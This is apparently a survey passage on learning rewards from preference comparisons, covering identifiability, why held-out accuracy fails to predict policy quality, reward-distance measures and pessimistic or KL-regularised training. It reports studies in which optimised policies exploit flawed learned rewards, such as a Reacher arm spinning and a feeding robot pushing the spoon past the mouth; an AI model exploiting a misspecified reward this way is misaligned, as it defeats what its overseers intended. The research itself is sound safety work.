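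The assumption can be false, however. If the same action in the same state can lead to either a slip or a success, a network that takes only the state and action as input has to give both the same reward, no matter how clearly labellers distinguish them. Longer clips reduce the problem because the network can assign the penalty to the next state, in which the robot is lying on the floor.

Comparing whole trajectories is less safe, even with this assumption. In the corridor, the left route beats the right one by 2 under both the true reward and the old advantages, so a labeller who judges strictly by return would give the same answers under either function. A network fitted to comparisons of complete routes could therefore learn the old advantages, which fail once the barrier is up.

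This happens because the old advantage function is the true reward plus a potential shaping term in which the old dynamics fix the next state's potential. Potential shaping is harmless under new dynamics only if the reward function depends on the actual next state.

A comparison of single steps would expose the mistake. Going left and going right both have a true reward of −1, so a labeller would choose each half the time, while the old advantages predict that the labeller would choose left 88% of the time. Asking people to compare complete routes makes regret and return agree, but it also removes the evidence that would distinguish a reward from an advantage function.

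### How much depends on the assumptions

In these theorems, "unlimited data" means that labellers compare every possible pair of segments, or of whole trajectories, often enough to reveal the exact probability of each answer. These pairs include behaviour that no sensible policy would show. A finite set of labels adds further errors.

The results for noisy comparisons also require a correct model of the labeller's mistakes. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for a success, −5 for a slip and 0 for standing still, but the labeller answers at random a tenth of the time and the engineer's formula omits this. The labeller then chooses standing still over a slip in 94.4% of comparisons instead of 99.3%, and the engineer infers a reward of −2.8 for a slip. The engineer also infers a reward of 0.9 for a success from comparisons with standing still.

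On the dry floor the mistake doesn't affect the robot's choice, because stepping is better under both the true and the learned reward. If the slip rate rises to 20%, the true average reward for stepping is −0.2 and the learned one is about 0.14, so the robot steps when it should stand still. More labels would only make the learner more certain of the wrong values. Skalse and colleagues consider it unlikely that real data will follow the assumed model perfectly, and leave the consequences to future work.

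### Feedback from several environments

Data from a second environment may reveal parts of the reward that data from the first can't. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data always reduces the ambiguity when each reveals something the other misses. They suggest collecting data from several environments, because most kinds of data have similar gaps within a single environment.

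*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies how a teacher should choose both the environments and the feedback. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as touching lava or being next to it, so each comparison rules out the weights that would rank the two trajectories in the wrong order.

Suppose every route through a building crosses the same carpet at the same moment. Comparing these routes cannot reveal whether the carpet is good or bad, but comparing routes in a second building can if some of them avoid the carpet. Larian and colleagues prove more generally that if trajectories in a second environment differ in some combination of features that never varies in the first, then some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from the first environment but contradicts feedback from the second.

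They also contrasted comparisons with demonstrations, corrections and emergency stops. With unlimited feedback in one environment, comparisons leave the smallest range of possible weights, except in special cases where two kinds of feedback are equally informative. A demonstration shows only that the best route beats the others from the same start, while comparisons also rank the bad routes.

The order changes when there is little feedback. In tests on one small grid with 1 to 20 pieces of feedback, demonstrations always left the smallest range, because each one implies that many alternatives are worse. Comparisons came close only at about 15 to 20 pieces. Their theoretical advantage may therefore be of little use to someone who can collect only a few labels.

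Their teaching method first chooses a small set of environments that together reveal as much as all the training environments, then chooses the most informative feedback within them. They tested it on 50 layouts of a six-by-six grid and 50 layouts of a grid with lava, holding out a fifth of each for testing and averaging the results over ten runs. With comparisons alone, the learned reward led to optimal behaviour in the unseen plain grids and nearly optimal behaviour in the unseen lava grids. The comparisons came from only six to eight environments on average.

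Choosing the same number of comparisons at random left clear losses in both. In the lava grids, random comparisons did even worse than random emergency stops, because two random trajectories rarely differ in how much lava they touch. A stop often comes just before the robot enters lava.

These results show that a few well-chosen comparisons can be enough for new layouts, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The teacher knew the true reward, used it to choose the feedback, and made no mistakes. The outcomes of actions were deterministic. The known features also helped considerably, because they let the learner score unseen transitions by adding up familiar parts. A neural network working from raw images may not do this correctly.

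*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards learned from demonstrations. It proves that a learner who chooses the dynamics in which an expert performs can obtain a reward that transfers to any other dynamics, up to an error from parts of the reward that none of the available dynamics reveal.

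## Whether accuracy on held-out comparisons predicts what an optimised policy does

An engineer with a few thousand labelled comparisons has to judge whether the learned reward is good enough to use. To check, the engineer usually sets some comparisons aside and measures the *held-out accuracy*, which is the share of them where the reward gives the higher total to the clip that the labeller chose. This takes little computation and doesn't require knowing the true reward.

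Training a policy on the learned reward is a more direct test, but it is slow, and a bad result may come from the training algorithm rather than the reward. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) avoids this slow training by comparing how the learned and true rewards rank trajectories. It argues that this comparison is a strong measure of agreement between the two rewards if the trajectories are numerous and varied enough.

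Accuracy on held-out comparisons can mislead because it averages over many pairs, while policy training searches for the single behaviour with the highest score. Suppose a learned reward ranks 100 clips correctly, except that it puts the worst one on top. The mistake affects 99 of the 4,950 pairs, so the accuracy is 98%, but a policy that maximises this reward will reproduce the worst clip. If the reward instead reversed only the order of the worst 50 clips, the accuracy would fall to 75%, but a policy that maximised it would still reproduce the best clip.

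Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of accuracy in work on language models, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They found that measures that weight each mistake by the harm it does in training usually predict the trained model's performance better than accuracy does, though sometimes still weakly.

### High accuracy, bad policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) systematically tested whether accurate rewards produce good policies in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot arm scratches a spot on a person's arm.

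For each task, Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward, then generated 324 trajectories by replacing anything from none to all of its actions with random ones. A program compared every pair by true return without error, producing 52,326 comparisons. The reward network had two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and its inputs included everything the true reward depended on. They then trained new policies on the frozen reward for a million steps and averaged the results over three random seeds. They measured the reward's accuracy on 1,770 comparisons between 60 other trajectories.

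In each pair of numbers below, the left one is for the policy trained on the learned reward and the right one is for a policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success rate | True return | Return under the learned reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 / 0.827 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 45.0 / 3.4 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 / 0.990 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 277.2 / 124.0 |
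| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 / 0.970 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 16.6 / 10.3 |

The last column shows that the learned rewards caused the failures, not the policy training. In all three tasks, the policy trained on the true reward scored lower under the learned reward than the failed policy did. It would have scored higher if training had merely failed to find good behaviour. Training had found behaviour that the learned reward rates above expert play, so a better algorithm would not have gone back to expert play.

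HalfCheetah gave the opposite result. With the same number of comparisons, the learned reward gave a score of 191 to the policy trained on it and 816 to the policy trained on the true reward. The learned reward therefore ranked the two policies correctly, and the poor result came from the training algorithm. Tien and colleagues think this task was easier because its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the network's inputs.

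More comparisons helped in some tasks. In Feeding, increasing the comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised accuracy from 89.1% to 97.6% and success from 5.7% to 60.3%. In Reacher, accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. Accuracy may track progress within one task, but about 97% accuracy came with 60% success in Feeding and 10% in Reacher.

The comparisons covered the whole range of skill, so these failures can't be explained by data being concentrated at one level. The mix of skill levels may even have inflated the accuracy. If the six levels of randomness contributed equal numbers of trajectories, about 84% of the pairs compared a more random trajectory with a less random one. A reward can rank most of these pairs correctly by using anything that changes as play gets worse, whether or not it matters to the task.

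### How the rewards went wrong

In Feeding, the network learned a reward that used signed distance to the mouth instead of absolute distance. Let d be the spoon's position in centimetres along a line through the mouth, negative in front of the face and zero at the mouth. A correct reward contains something like −|d|, which is highest at the mouth. A reward of d has the same values until the spoon passes the mouth, but ten centimetres beyond it, d is +10 while −|d| is −10.

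Nearly all the trajectories approached the face from the front, so a reward that peaks at the mouth and one that keeps rising beyond it both predict their ranking well. Tien and colleagues looked at how the learned reward responded to small changes in each input. Its slope along the front-to-back direction should have reversed at the mouth but stayed almost constant, and the policy trained on it moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

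The Reacher policy learned to fold its arm and spin. In the comparison data, states with high reward had slightly higher joint speeds, and the network gave speed a small positive weight. If the weight were 0.05 per unit of speed and speeds in the data stayed below 5, the bonus would never exceed 0.25 per step and would change few rankings. An arm spinning at 200 would get a bonus of 10 per step. The network had correctly scored a trajectory with a folded arm below one that reached the target, but it still overrated a folded arm that also spun very fast.

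The reward for Itch Scratching had both kinds of mistake. It put too much weight on the motor commands for two of the arm's joints and treated a signed distance as an absolute one. The robot held its tool near the itch while turning the last section of its arm in circles.

A learned reward can predict held-out comparisons well but produce bad behaviour when a policy maximises it, which Tien and colleagues call *reward misidentification*. One cause is *causal confusion*, in which a model relies on a feature that is only correlated with the real cause of the labels.

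### What made the failures worse

Removing irrelevant inputs helped a great deal in Reacher, where the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the motor commands. Joint angles and speeds are irrelevant, and the policy's performance fell almost linearly with the number of them Tien and colleagues left in. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help in Feeding, because the misleading input there was the distance to the mouth, which the reward depends on.

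Larger networks did not reliably perform better. Performance improved steadily with network size only in Feeding with the full set of comparisons. In Reacher, performance rose at first and then fell below that of the smallest network, and with only 780 comparisons larger networks did worse.

Mistaken labels harmed the policy much more than they harmed the reward's accuracy on held-out comparisons. Tien and colleagues simulated labellers who chose with Bradley–Terry probabilities, gave less weight to the early part of a trajectory, skipped pairs in which both trajectories were bad, or gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The Bradley–Terry labeller got fewer than 3% of the labels wrong. The reward learned from those labels was at least as accurate on the test set as one learned from perfect labels, but its policy was far worse. Some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy also led to worse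 behaviour than rewards with 98.5% accuracy learned from fewer comparisons.

Hiding information from the reward network was equally harmful when the labels depended on it. When the network in Feeding couldn't see what happened to the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food either, so only the reward needed this information. The 97.3% is far above the 60.3% in the main experiment, so results in Feeding seem to depend heavily on details of the setup.

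Finally, some causes were too complicated for the network to learn. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The inputs contained all of this information in raw form, but the robot still couldn't scratch after training with more comparisons, bigger networks and perfect labels. Performance rose sharply once Tien and colleagues added a single input indicating whether a scratch had just occurred, but an engineer can add that input only if they already know how to define a scratch.

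### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Rankings ignore how far apart two scores are, so researchers have looked for better ways to compare a learned reward with the true one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes any potential shaping, since this doesn't affect the best policy. The corrected reward is

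$$R_{\text{corrected}}(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\,\bigl(m(s') - \bar m\bigr)$$

Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s, over random actions and independently random next states, and m̄ is the average of m(s) over random states. If shaping subtracts 10 from every reward for leaving a doorway, the first term falls by 10 there, but so does the average reward for leaving it. The formula subtracts that average, so the change cancels. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over some collection of transitions, known as the *coverage distribution*, and converts it to a distance:

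$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and scale, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

The answer depends on which transitions are used to compute the correlation. In the Feeding task, Tien and colleagues measured the learned reward's distance from the true reward separately on the comparison data and on the states that policies visited during training.

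| Feeding reward learned from | Distance on the comparison data | Distance on the states visited later |
|---|---:|---:|
| Perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The reward learned from noisy labels seems to have been the better one on the comparison data, but it was the worse one on the states the policy went on to visit. The differences are small, as all four distances correspond to correlations between about 0.95 and 0.97. An engineer who saw only these numbers would be unlikely to guess that one of the policies was much worse.

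A test with two sizes of network gave a clearer result. The larger network's reward was slightly closer to the true reward on the comparison data (a distance of 0.210, against 0.233 for the smaller network), but further from it on the states the policy visited later (0.707 against 0.598). A distance of 0.707 means the learned reward had essentially no correlation with the true reward on those states.

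Gleave and colleagues had already proved a bound that shows why the choice matters. The true return lost by following the learned reward's best policy is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where ‖R‖₂ is the overall size of the true reward. K is the largest ratio between how often the best policy for either reward makes a transition and how often that transition appears in the coverage distribution. If a policy has a 10% chance of making a transition at some step, and that transition forms 0.01% of the coverage distribution, K is at least 1,000. If it never appears there, no finite K exists and the bound says nothing.

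They also built a reward, which they called Mirage, to exploit this gap. It matched the true reward for a small maze everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it was higher than at the goal. They compared Mirage with a reward learned from comparisons. A policy trained on the true reward had a return of −5.2.

| Reward | Distance on random play | Distance on expert play | Distance on a mixture | True return of the trained policy |
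|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looks like the better reward when evaluated on random or expert play alone. Its flaw shows up only when the two are mixed, because the expert part gets round the wall and the random part then strays from the path to the goal.

The reward learned from comparisons also worked when Gleave and colleagues moved the maze's wall, creating the same altered layout that Fu and colleagues had used for rewards learned from demonstrations. New policies trained there on the learned reward had a true return of −5.0, compared with −6.6 for policies trained on the true reward. This is one of the few direct tests of a comparison-based reward in a changed layout, though the task was very simple.

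Another problem with using EPIC on learned rewards is that it pairs states at random, so it evaluates the reward on impossible transitions, such as a robot jumping across a room. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out that a ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 pairings of one state with another, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 transitions. They propose a variant that does not need such complete data.

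*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) showed that EPIC distances computed on random play can rank rewards in the wrong order. In a version of Reacher, a reward learned from comparisons was closer to the true reward (0.165) than one fitted directly to reward values (0.182). But the policy trained on the first had a return of 32.8, compared with 82.3 for the second and 82.4 for the true reward. The paper's own measure, DARD, uses a model of the dynamics to stay close to possible transitions, and it ranked the two rewards correctly. However, it assumes that the dynamics will stay much the same, so it is less suitable for reusing a reward under new dynamics.

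Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that Gleave and colleagues' bound depends on the size of the reward values, which can be large even when the best and worst policies differ little in return. They prove that EPIC gives no bound on the loss as a fraction of that difference, and propose a family of measures that do. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with the actual loss was 0.856 for one of their measures, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. In a continuous Reacher task, however, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was about 0.9 instead of 0 because of sampling error.

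All these measures need a true reward, or a trusted substitute, to compare against. They are useful in experiments, but engineers collect comparisons because they don't have the true reward.

### Two attempted repairs

If problems start when the policy leaves the comparison data, an obvious response is to penalise it for leaving. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish state-action pairs in the comparison data from those visited during policy training. They used its output to estimate how far the policy had moved from the comparison data, and subtracted a multiple of this estimate from the learned reward. They tried multipliers from 0.01 to 10.

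The policies got worse with the classifier penalty. Like the reward, the classifier was a learned function, and it stayed fixed during policy training, so the policy could find states where both were wrong. Tien and colleagues still expect that some other penalty could work. A classifier that kept learning as the policy trained would have been a fairer test of the idea.

In an appendix, Tien and colleagues report that the policy stayed poor even when they kept collecting new comparisons, although held-out accuracy stayed very high. Starting from their existing data, they repeated a cycle 50 times, each time taking ten trajectories from the newest policy, comparing them with one another and with the old trajectories, and then updating the reward and the policy. On the view that a learned reward works only while labels keep coming, the new comparisons should have helped more.

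This result is evidence against the idea that fresh comparisons automatically repair a reward, but the paper describes the experiment as preliminary. Each cycle continued training the same reward network and policy, so early mistakes may have persisted. The experiment also didn't vary how many comparisons each cycle added, or how much weight they had relative to the tens of thousands in a large starting set.

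### What synthetic labels and small networks leave uncertain

Tien and colleagues chose tasks in which they had already found that a learned reward could predict held-out comparisons accurately and still produce a poor policy, so their results can't show how common this failure is. In a fourth task, Lunar Lander, a policy trained on a learned reward with 94.3% accuracy had a return of −747, compared with 179 for a policy trained on the true reward. The problem was mostly absent in HalfCheetah and in the maze used by Gleave and colleagues.

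The labels came from a program that added up rewards over whole trajectories. A person might judge by something else, such as the quality of the decisions or one memorable mistake, and would make errors that the four simulated labellers did not. A person would certainly mark down a trajectory in which the spoon went behind the patient's head, but only if shown one, and hardly any of the original trajectories included this.

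The networks were also tiny by current standards, with at most four layers of 256 units, and their inputs were short lists of numbers. These tests therefore can't establish whether a large network pretrained on images or text would do better. Such a network might represent "near the mouth" correctly from the start, but it might equally fit many more coincidences in the labels.

### Reward confusion in recorded data

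Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, studied preference learning from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. They built six small grid tasks, each with a deliberate spurious correlation. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. Successful agents stop at the goal, so calm water predicts success in most recordings, even though the water settles wherever the agent stops. In the other three, the goal's position or colour was usually the same in training but varied in testing.

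At most 10% of the recordings had a low return, because real failures are expensive and engineers tend to record few. This makes the confusion worse, since correcting it requires recordings of an agent standing idle in the wrong place.

The proposed remedy, IMPEC, builds a ranked list of recordings. Its reward network has a probability distribution over its weights, which gives an estimate of the network's uncertainty. IMPEC selects the recording whose rank would reduce that uncertainty most, and the labeller compares it with recordings already in the list to find its place. If the list has 29 recordings, this takes about five comparisons, and the new position implies how the new recording compares with each of the 29.

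With the same total number of questions, IMPEC had a higher average return than random comparisons in all six tasks. For example, it averaged 17.7 against 8.7 when agents had to cross a row of lava. But each average came from only five runs, and the advantage was clearly significant in just one task. In the others, p-values ranged from 0.08 to 0.37. IMPEC's main benefit was that fewer runs learned the wrong goal. In a separate set of runs, 2 of 25 failed with IMPEC and 6 of 25 with random comparisons, though this difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.08).

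Random comparisons became as consistent as IMPEC only with 1,500 comparisons, five times the number of questions used for IMPEC. More data probably helped more here than in Reacher because the recordings included some counterexamples, and a larger sample contained more of them. The ranking method relies on consistent answers, since one wrong answer can misplace a recording and create many wrong labels. Chen and colleagues kept label noise low and list this as a limitation.

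### Testing on comparisons that break the coincidence

More recent studies have found the same pattern in other settings, though they don't repeat Tien and colleagues' experiments. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trained a language reward model to pick the odd one out from lists such as four fruits and one other food. On lists from other categories it often did no better than chance, probably because it had learned to pick whatever wasn't a fruit.

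In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) ran a closer follow-up with a simulated robot arm. The arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, and within each training task the larger cube always had the same colour. They then swapped the colours and measured accuracy again. The figures below are averages over three seeds for rewards that used camera images.

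| Task | One task, usual colours | One task, swapped | Four tasks, swapped | Four tasks with reasons, swapped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pick | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.533 | 0.960 |
| Push | 1.000 | 0.610 | 0.867 | 1.000 |
| Place | 0.980 | 0.460 | 0.833 | 1.000 |
| Pull | 1.000 | 0.053 | 0.587 | 0.980 |

An accuracy of 0.053 is much worse than guessing. The Pull reward had learned colour almost perfectly and size hardly at all. Its training comparisons could not have corrected this, because every one could be explained by either colour or size. Learning four tasks together helped, because the larger cube was red in two and blue in the other two.

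The method in the last column adds a stated reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space of numbers that the network uses to describe a trajectory. The network is then trained so that the part of the description along that direction accounts for the choice and the rest scores both trajectories equally. When the reward used positions and other measurements instead of images, adding reasons to only a quarter of the comparisons raised accuracy on the swapped Pick task from 54.0% to 78.3%. Increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 made little difference to the methods without this constraint.

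Policies trained with these rewards in the swapped scenes generally performed better when the rewards were more accurate there. Accuracy on held-out comparisons can therefore help predict how well a policy will perform if the comparisons come from the conditions in which it will act. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) similarly warns that, for language models, benchmark accuracy may mislead when the benchmark's answers differ from those the policy produces during training.

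However, Hwang and colleagues trained their policies on recorded trajectories, so the policies couldn't discover a behaviour like Reacher's spinning and collect reward for it. A program also supplied the labels and the reasons, and in the cube tasks the reason was always correct. The researchers could build the swapped test set only because they already knew that colour was the coincidental cue.

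## How far errors grow when the policy leaves the comparison data

A learned reward can be accurate on average over the comparison data and still be badly wrong about one policy, as the spinning Reacher arm showed. The error for that policy has a mathematical limit, which depends on the reward's average error on the data and on how much more often some situations occur under the policy than in the data.

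### The coverage bound

Let e(s,a) be the learned reward minus the true reward for action a in state s. Let μ(s,a) be the share of steps in the comparison data with that state and action, and d(s,a) the share of the policy's own steps. The learned reward misjudges the policy's average reward per step by the sum of d × e. Multiplying and dividing by μ turns this sum into an average over the data:

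$$\sum_{s,a} d\,e = \sum_{s,a} \mu \cdot \frac{d}{\mu} \cdot e$$

This step works only if μ is above zero wherever d is. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the root mean square of one factor times the root mean square of the other, so

$$\Bigl|\sum_{s,a} d\,e\Bigr| \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_{s,a} \mu \left(\frac{d}{\mu}\right)^2}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,a} \mu\, e^2}$$

The first root measures coverage. It equals 1 if the policy visits everything exactly as often as it appears in the data, and it grows as the policy concentrates on things that are rare in the data. The second root is the reward's root mean squared error on the data. For the total return of an episode with H steps, both sides are H times as large.

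Suppose the learned reward is 10 too high in one situation, which accounts for one in 10,000 steps in the data, and exact everywhere else. Its mean squared error on the data is 100/10,000, or 0.01, so its root mean squared error is 0.1. The table shows what happens as a policy spends more time in that situation and splits the rest of its time among the other situations in the same proportions as in the data.

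| Share of the policy's time in the faulty situation | Actual misjudgement per step | Bound |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01%, as in the data | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 5 | 5.00 |

When the policy spends 50% of its time in the misjudged situation, it visits that situation 5,000 times as often as the data do. The mean square of the ratio is about 2,500 and its root about 50, so the bound is 50 × 0.1 = 5, which matches the actual error. The bound is loose for a policy that behaves like the data, but tight for one that often visits the misjudged situation. Optimisation tends to push the policy towards that situation because its learned reward is 10 too high.

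The derivation doesn't use the dynamics, so the bound still holds after the environment changes if the reward depends only on the state and the action. Here d describes where the policy goes in the new environment.

### Comparisons limit only errors in differences

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons identify only differences in reward, so an engineer can't calculate the root mean squared error from them.

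A version of the bound uses only such differences. Let D be the root mean squared error in the predicted difference between the returns of two trajectories drawn independently from the data. The learned reward then misjudges the gap between the policy's return and the data's average return by at most

$$\sqrt{\chi^2}\cdot\frac{D}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{\tau} \mu(\tau)\left(\frac{d(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}\right)^2 - 1$$

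Here τ is a whole trajectory, and χ² (the chi-squared divergence) is the squared coverage term minus 1. A constant added to every return cancels out. The gap is enough to choose between policies, because subtracting the same average from both doesn't change which is better.

A whole trajectory can be far more common under the policy than in the comparison data, even when the difference at each step is small. Suppose the data were collected by choosing between two actions at random at each of 20 steps, while the policy always takes the first. That action is only twice as common under the policy as in the data at any one step, but the full trajectory is 2²⁰ (about a million) times as common.

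### An accurate reward that leads to a bad policy

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove that the best-fitting reward can become steadily more accurate on the data while the policy that maximises it stays bad. Their example is a single decision among four actions. The reward is a weighted sum of two features, with true weights −1 and 0.1.

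| Action | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 | All but one of the n, against B |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1 | The same, plus one against C |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | One, against B |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | None |

In the single comparison between B and C, the labeller mistakenly picks B about 27% of the time. When this happens, training gives feature 1 a positive weight, so A and B look better than C and D. The policy that maximises this reward picks A or B, both at least 1 worse than D. More comparisons between A and B can't correct the mistake, because both actions have feature 1. The mistake affects only one of the n comparisons, so its contribution to the average error shrinks as n grows, but the policy's loss, averaged over possible datasets, stays above 0.1 however large n becomes.

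A *pessimistic* method avoids this. It keeps every pair of weights that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best pair, and rates each action by the lowest reward that any of them gives it. One answer barely constrains the weight of feature 1, so A and B could still be very bad, and the method gives them low ratings. D depends only on feature 2, and the many comparisons between A and B show that this feature is worth about 0.1. With enough comparisons, the method picks D even though no comparison included it.

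In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the fitted reward's error shrank as expected, but the policy that maximized that reward still performed badly. The pessimistic policy's loss, however, fell towards zero.

The proof shows why pessimism needs less from the data. Let J be a policy's true return, Ĵ the estimate used to choose a policy, π\* the best policy and π̂ the chosen one. Then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \bigl[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\bigr] + \bigl[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\bigr] + \bigl[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\bigr]$$

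The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ has the highest estimate. The last bracket is the amount by which the method overestimates the value of π̂. This can be large with a best-fit reward, because maximising the estimate tends to select policies whose value is overestimated. With a pessimistic estimate, it is never positive as long as the true reward is among those the method kept. That leaves only the first bracket, which involves only the best policy, so the data have to cover that policy but not every policy the optimiser might evaluate.

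Under this condition, Zhu and colleagues show that the loss falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the loss takes four times as many comparisons. They assume a bounded reward that is linear in known features, labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model and, for tasks with many steps, known dynamics. They also analyse nonlinear reward functions, which include most neural networks, but their upper bound on the reward's error then includes a term that doesn't shrink with more data.

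### Pessimism with more general rewards

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) drops the requirement that the reward be linear. Its method finds the reward that makes the labels most probable, then keeps every candidate that makes them nearly as probable. Under each candidate, it subtracts a reference policy's return from the return of every policy being considered. It then picks the policy whose lowest difference across the candidates is highest. The subtraction is needed because comparisons limit only differences in return. Without it, a candidate could make every policy look bad by lowering all returns equally.

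The method can learn a policy that performs nearly as well as any target policy the data cover, and Zhan and colleagues extend this guarantee to unknown dynamics. They also analyse labellers who compare single actions by their advantage, as in the regret view. In that case, the data must cover pairs of actions instead of whole trajectories, and the number of comparisons needed depends on the range of the advantages, which can be much smaller than the range of returns.

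Finding the best worst case is computationally hard in general, so Zhan and colleagues suggest an approximation that replaces the limit on candidates with a penalty. Taking the lowest score from an ensemble of reward networks is a substitute that takes less computation, but like averaging, it can't correct a mistake that all the networks share.

Pessimism also works when the learner chooses which comparisons to have labeled. In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) prove that their pessimistic policy's loss falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels.

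### How many comparisons a long task needs

The factor of a million in the 20-step example would make guarantees useless for most robot tasks. Ren and Xie (2026) prove in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that coverage of individual steps can be enough, even though labellers compare whole trajectories.

Their algorithm alternates between two steps. It first searches for a reward and a value function that fit the comparisons and the recorded transitions but rate the current policy as low as possible relative to the data. It then makes the actions that still look good more probable. After many rounds, the agent picks one round's policy at random and follows it for a whole episode. Apart from errors caused by the choice of function class and a limited number of rounds, its expected loss is of order

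$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

H is the number of steps and n is the number of comparisons. C is the largest ratio, across all steps and state–action pairs, of how often the best policy visits a pair at a step to how often that pair appears in the data at the same step. In the 20-step example, C is 2. If a task becomes twice as long, keeping the total loss the same requires 16 times as many comparisons, or four times as many if the acceptable loss also doubles.

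The result depends on several assumptions:

- The true reward is between 0 and 1 at each step, adds up over the trajectory, and belongs to the set of functions the learner considers.
- The value functions the learner considers can represent the results of its calculations, at least approximately.
- Both trajectories in each pair come independently from the same policy, and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.

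The full bound also contains constants that depend on the comparison model and could be large when returns vary widely. A labeller who follows the model picks the better trajectory more than 99.99% of the time whether its return is higher by 10 or by 12, so the answers contain little information about the size of the difference.

Ren and Xie's result is in some tension with earlier theory. Zhan and colleagues prove lower bounds showing that covering each step is not enough, and *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats coverage of whole trajectories as essential. Ren and Xie's stronger assumptions probably account for the difference, since Zhan and colleagues allow rewards that aren't sums of per-step rewards, and pairs whose two trajectories come from different sources.

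The assumption that rewards add up across steps matters a great deal. Ren and Xie also study tasks in which a trajectory succeeds only if every step does, and the data record only success or failure. Even with deterministic dynamics and C no larger than 2, any learner may need more than 2^(H−2) trajectories, where H is the number of steps, to bring its expected loss below one eighth. That is about 262,000 trajectories for 20 steps and 268 million for 30.

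### Staying close to a known policy

Pessimism penalises uncertainty about the reward, but engineers who train language models more often penalise distance from a *reference policy*, usually the model before training on the reward. They maximise the learned reward minus β times the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new policy's choices. Zhu and colleagues see this as a practical form of pessimism, since it tends to keep the policy where there are data.

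For a single decision, the best policy under this objective is

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\bigl(\hat r(s,a)/\beta\bigr)$$

Suppose the reference policy takes an unusual action once in 10,000 decisions, and the learned reward gives that action 10 and every other action 0. Training on this reward changes the policy in the same way whether the 10 is a mistake or the action is a real improvement.

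| β | Share of decisions that use the unusual action | Misjudgement if the 10 is a mistake | Average reward missed if the 10 is real |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | almost 100% | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 69% | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.15 | 9.85 |
| 5 | 0.07% | 0.007 | 9.99 |

A small change in β thus takes the policy from exploiting the action to almost ignoring it.

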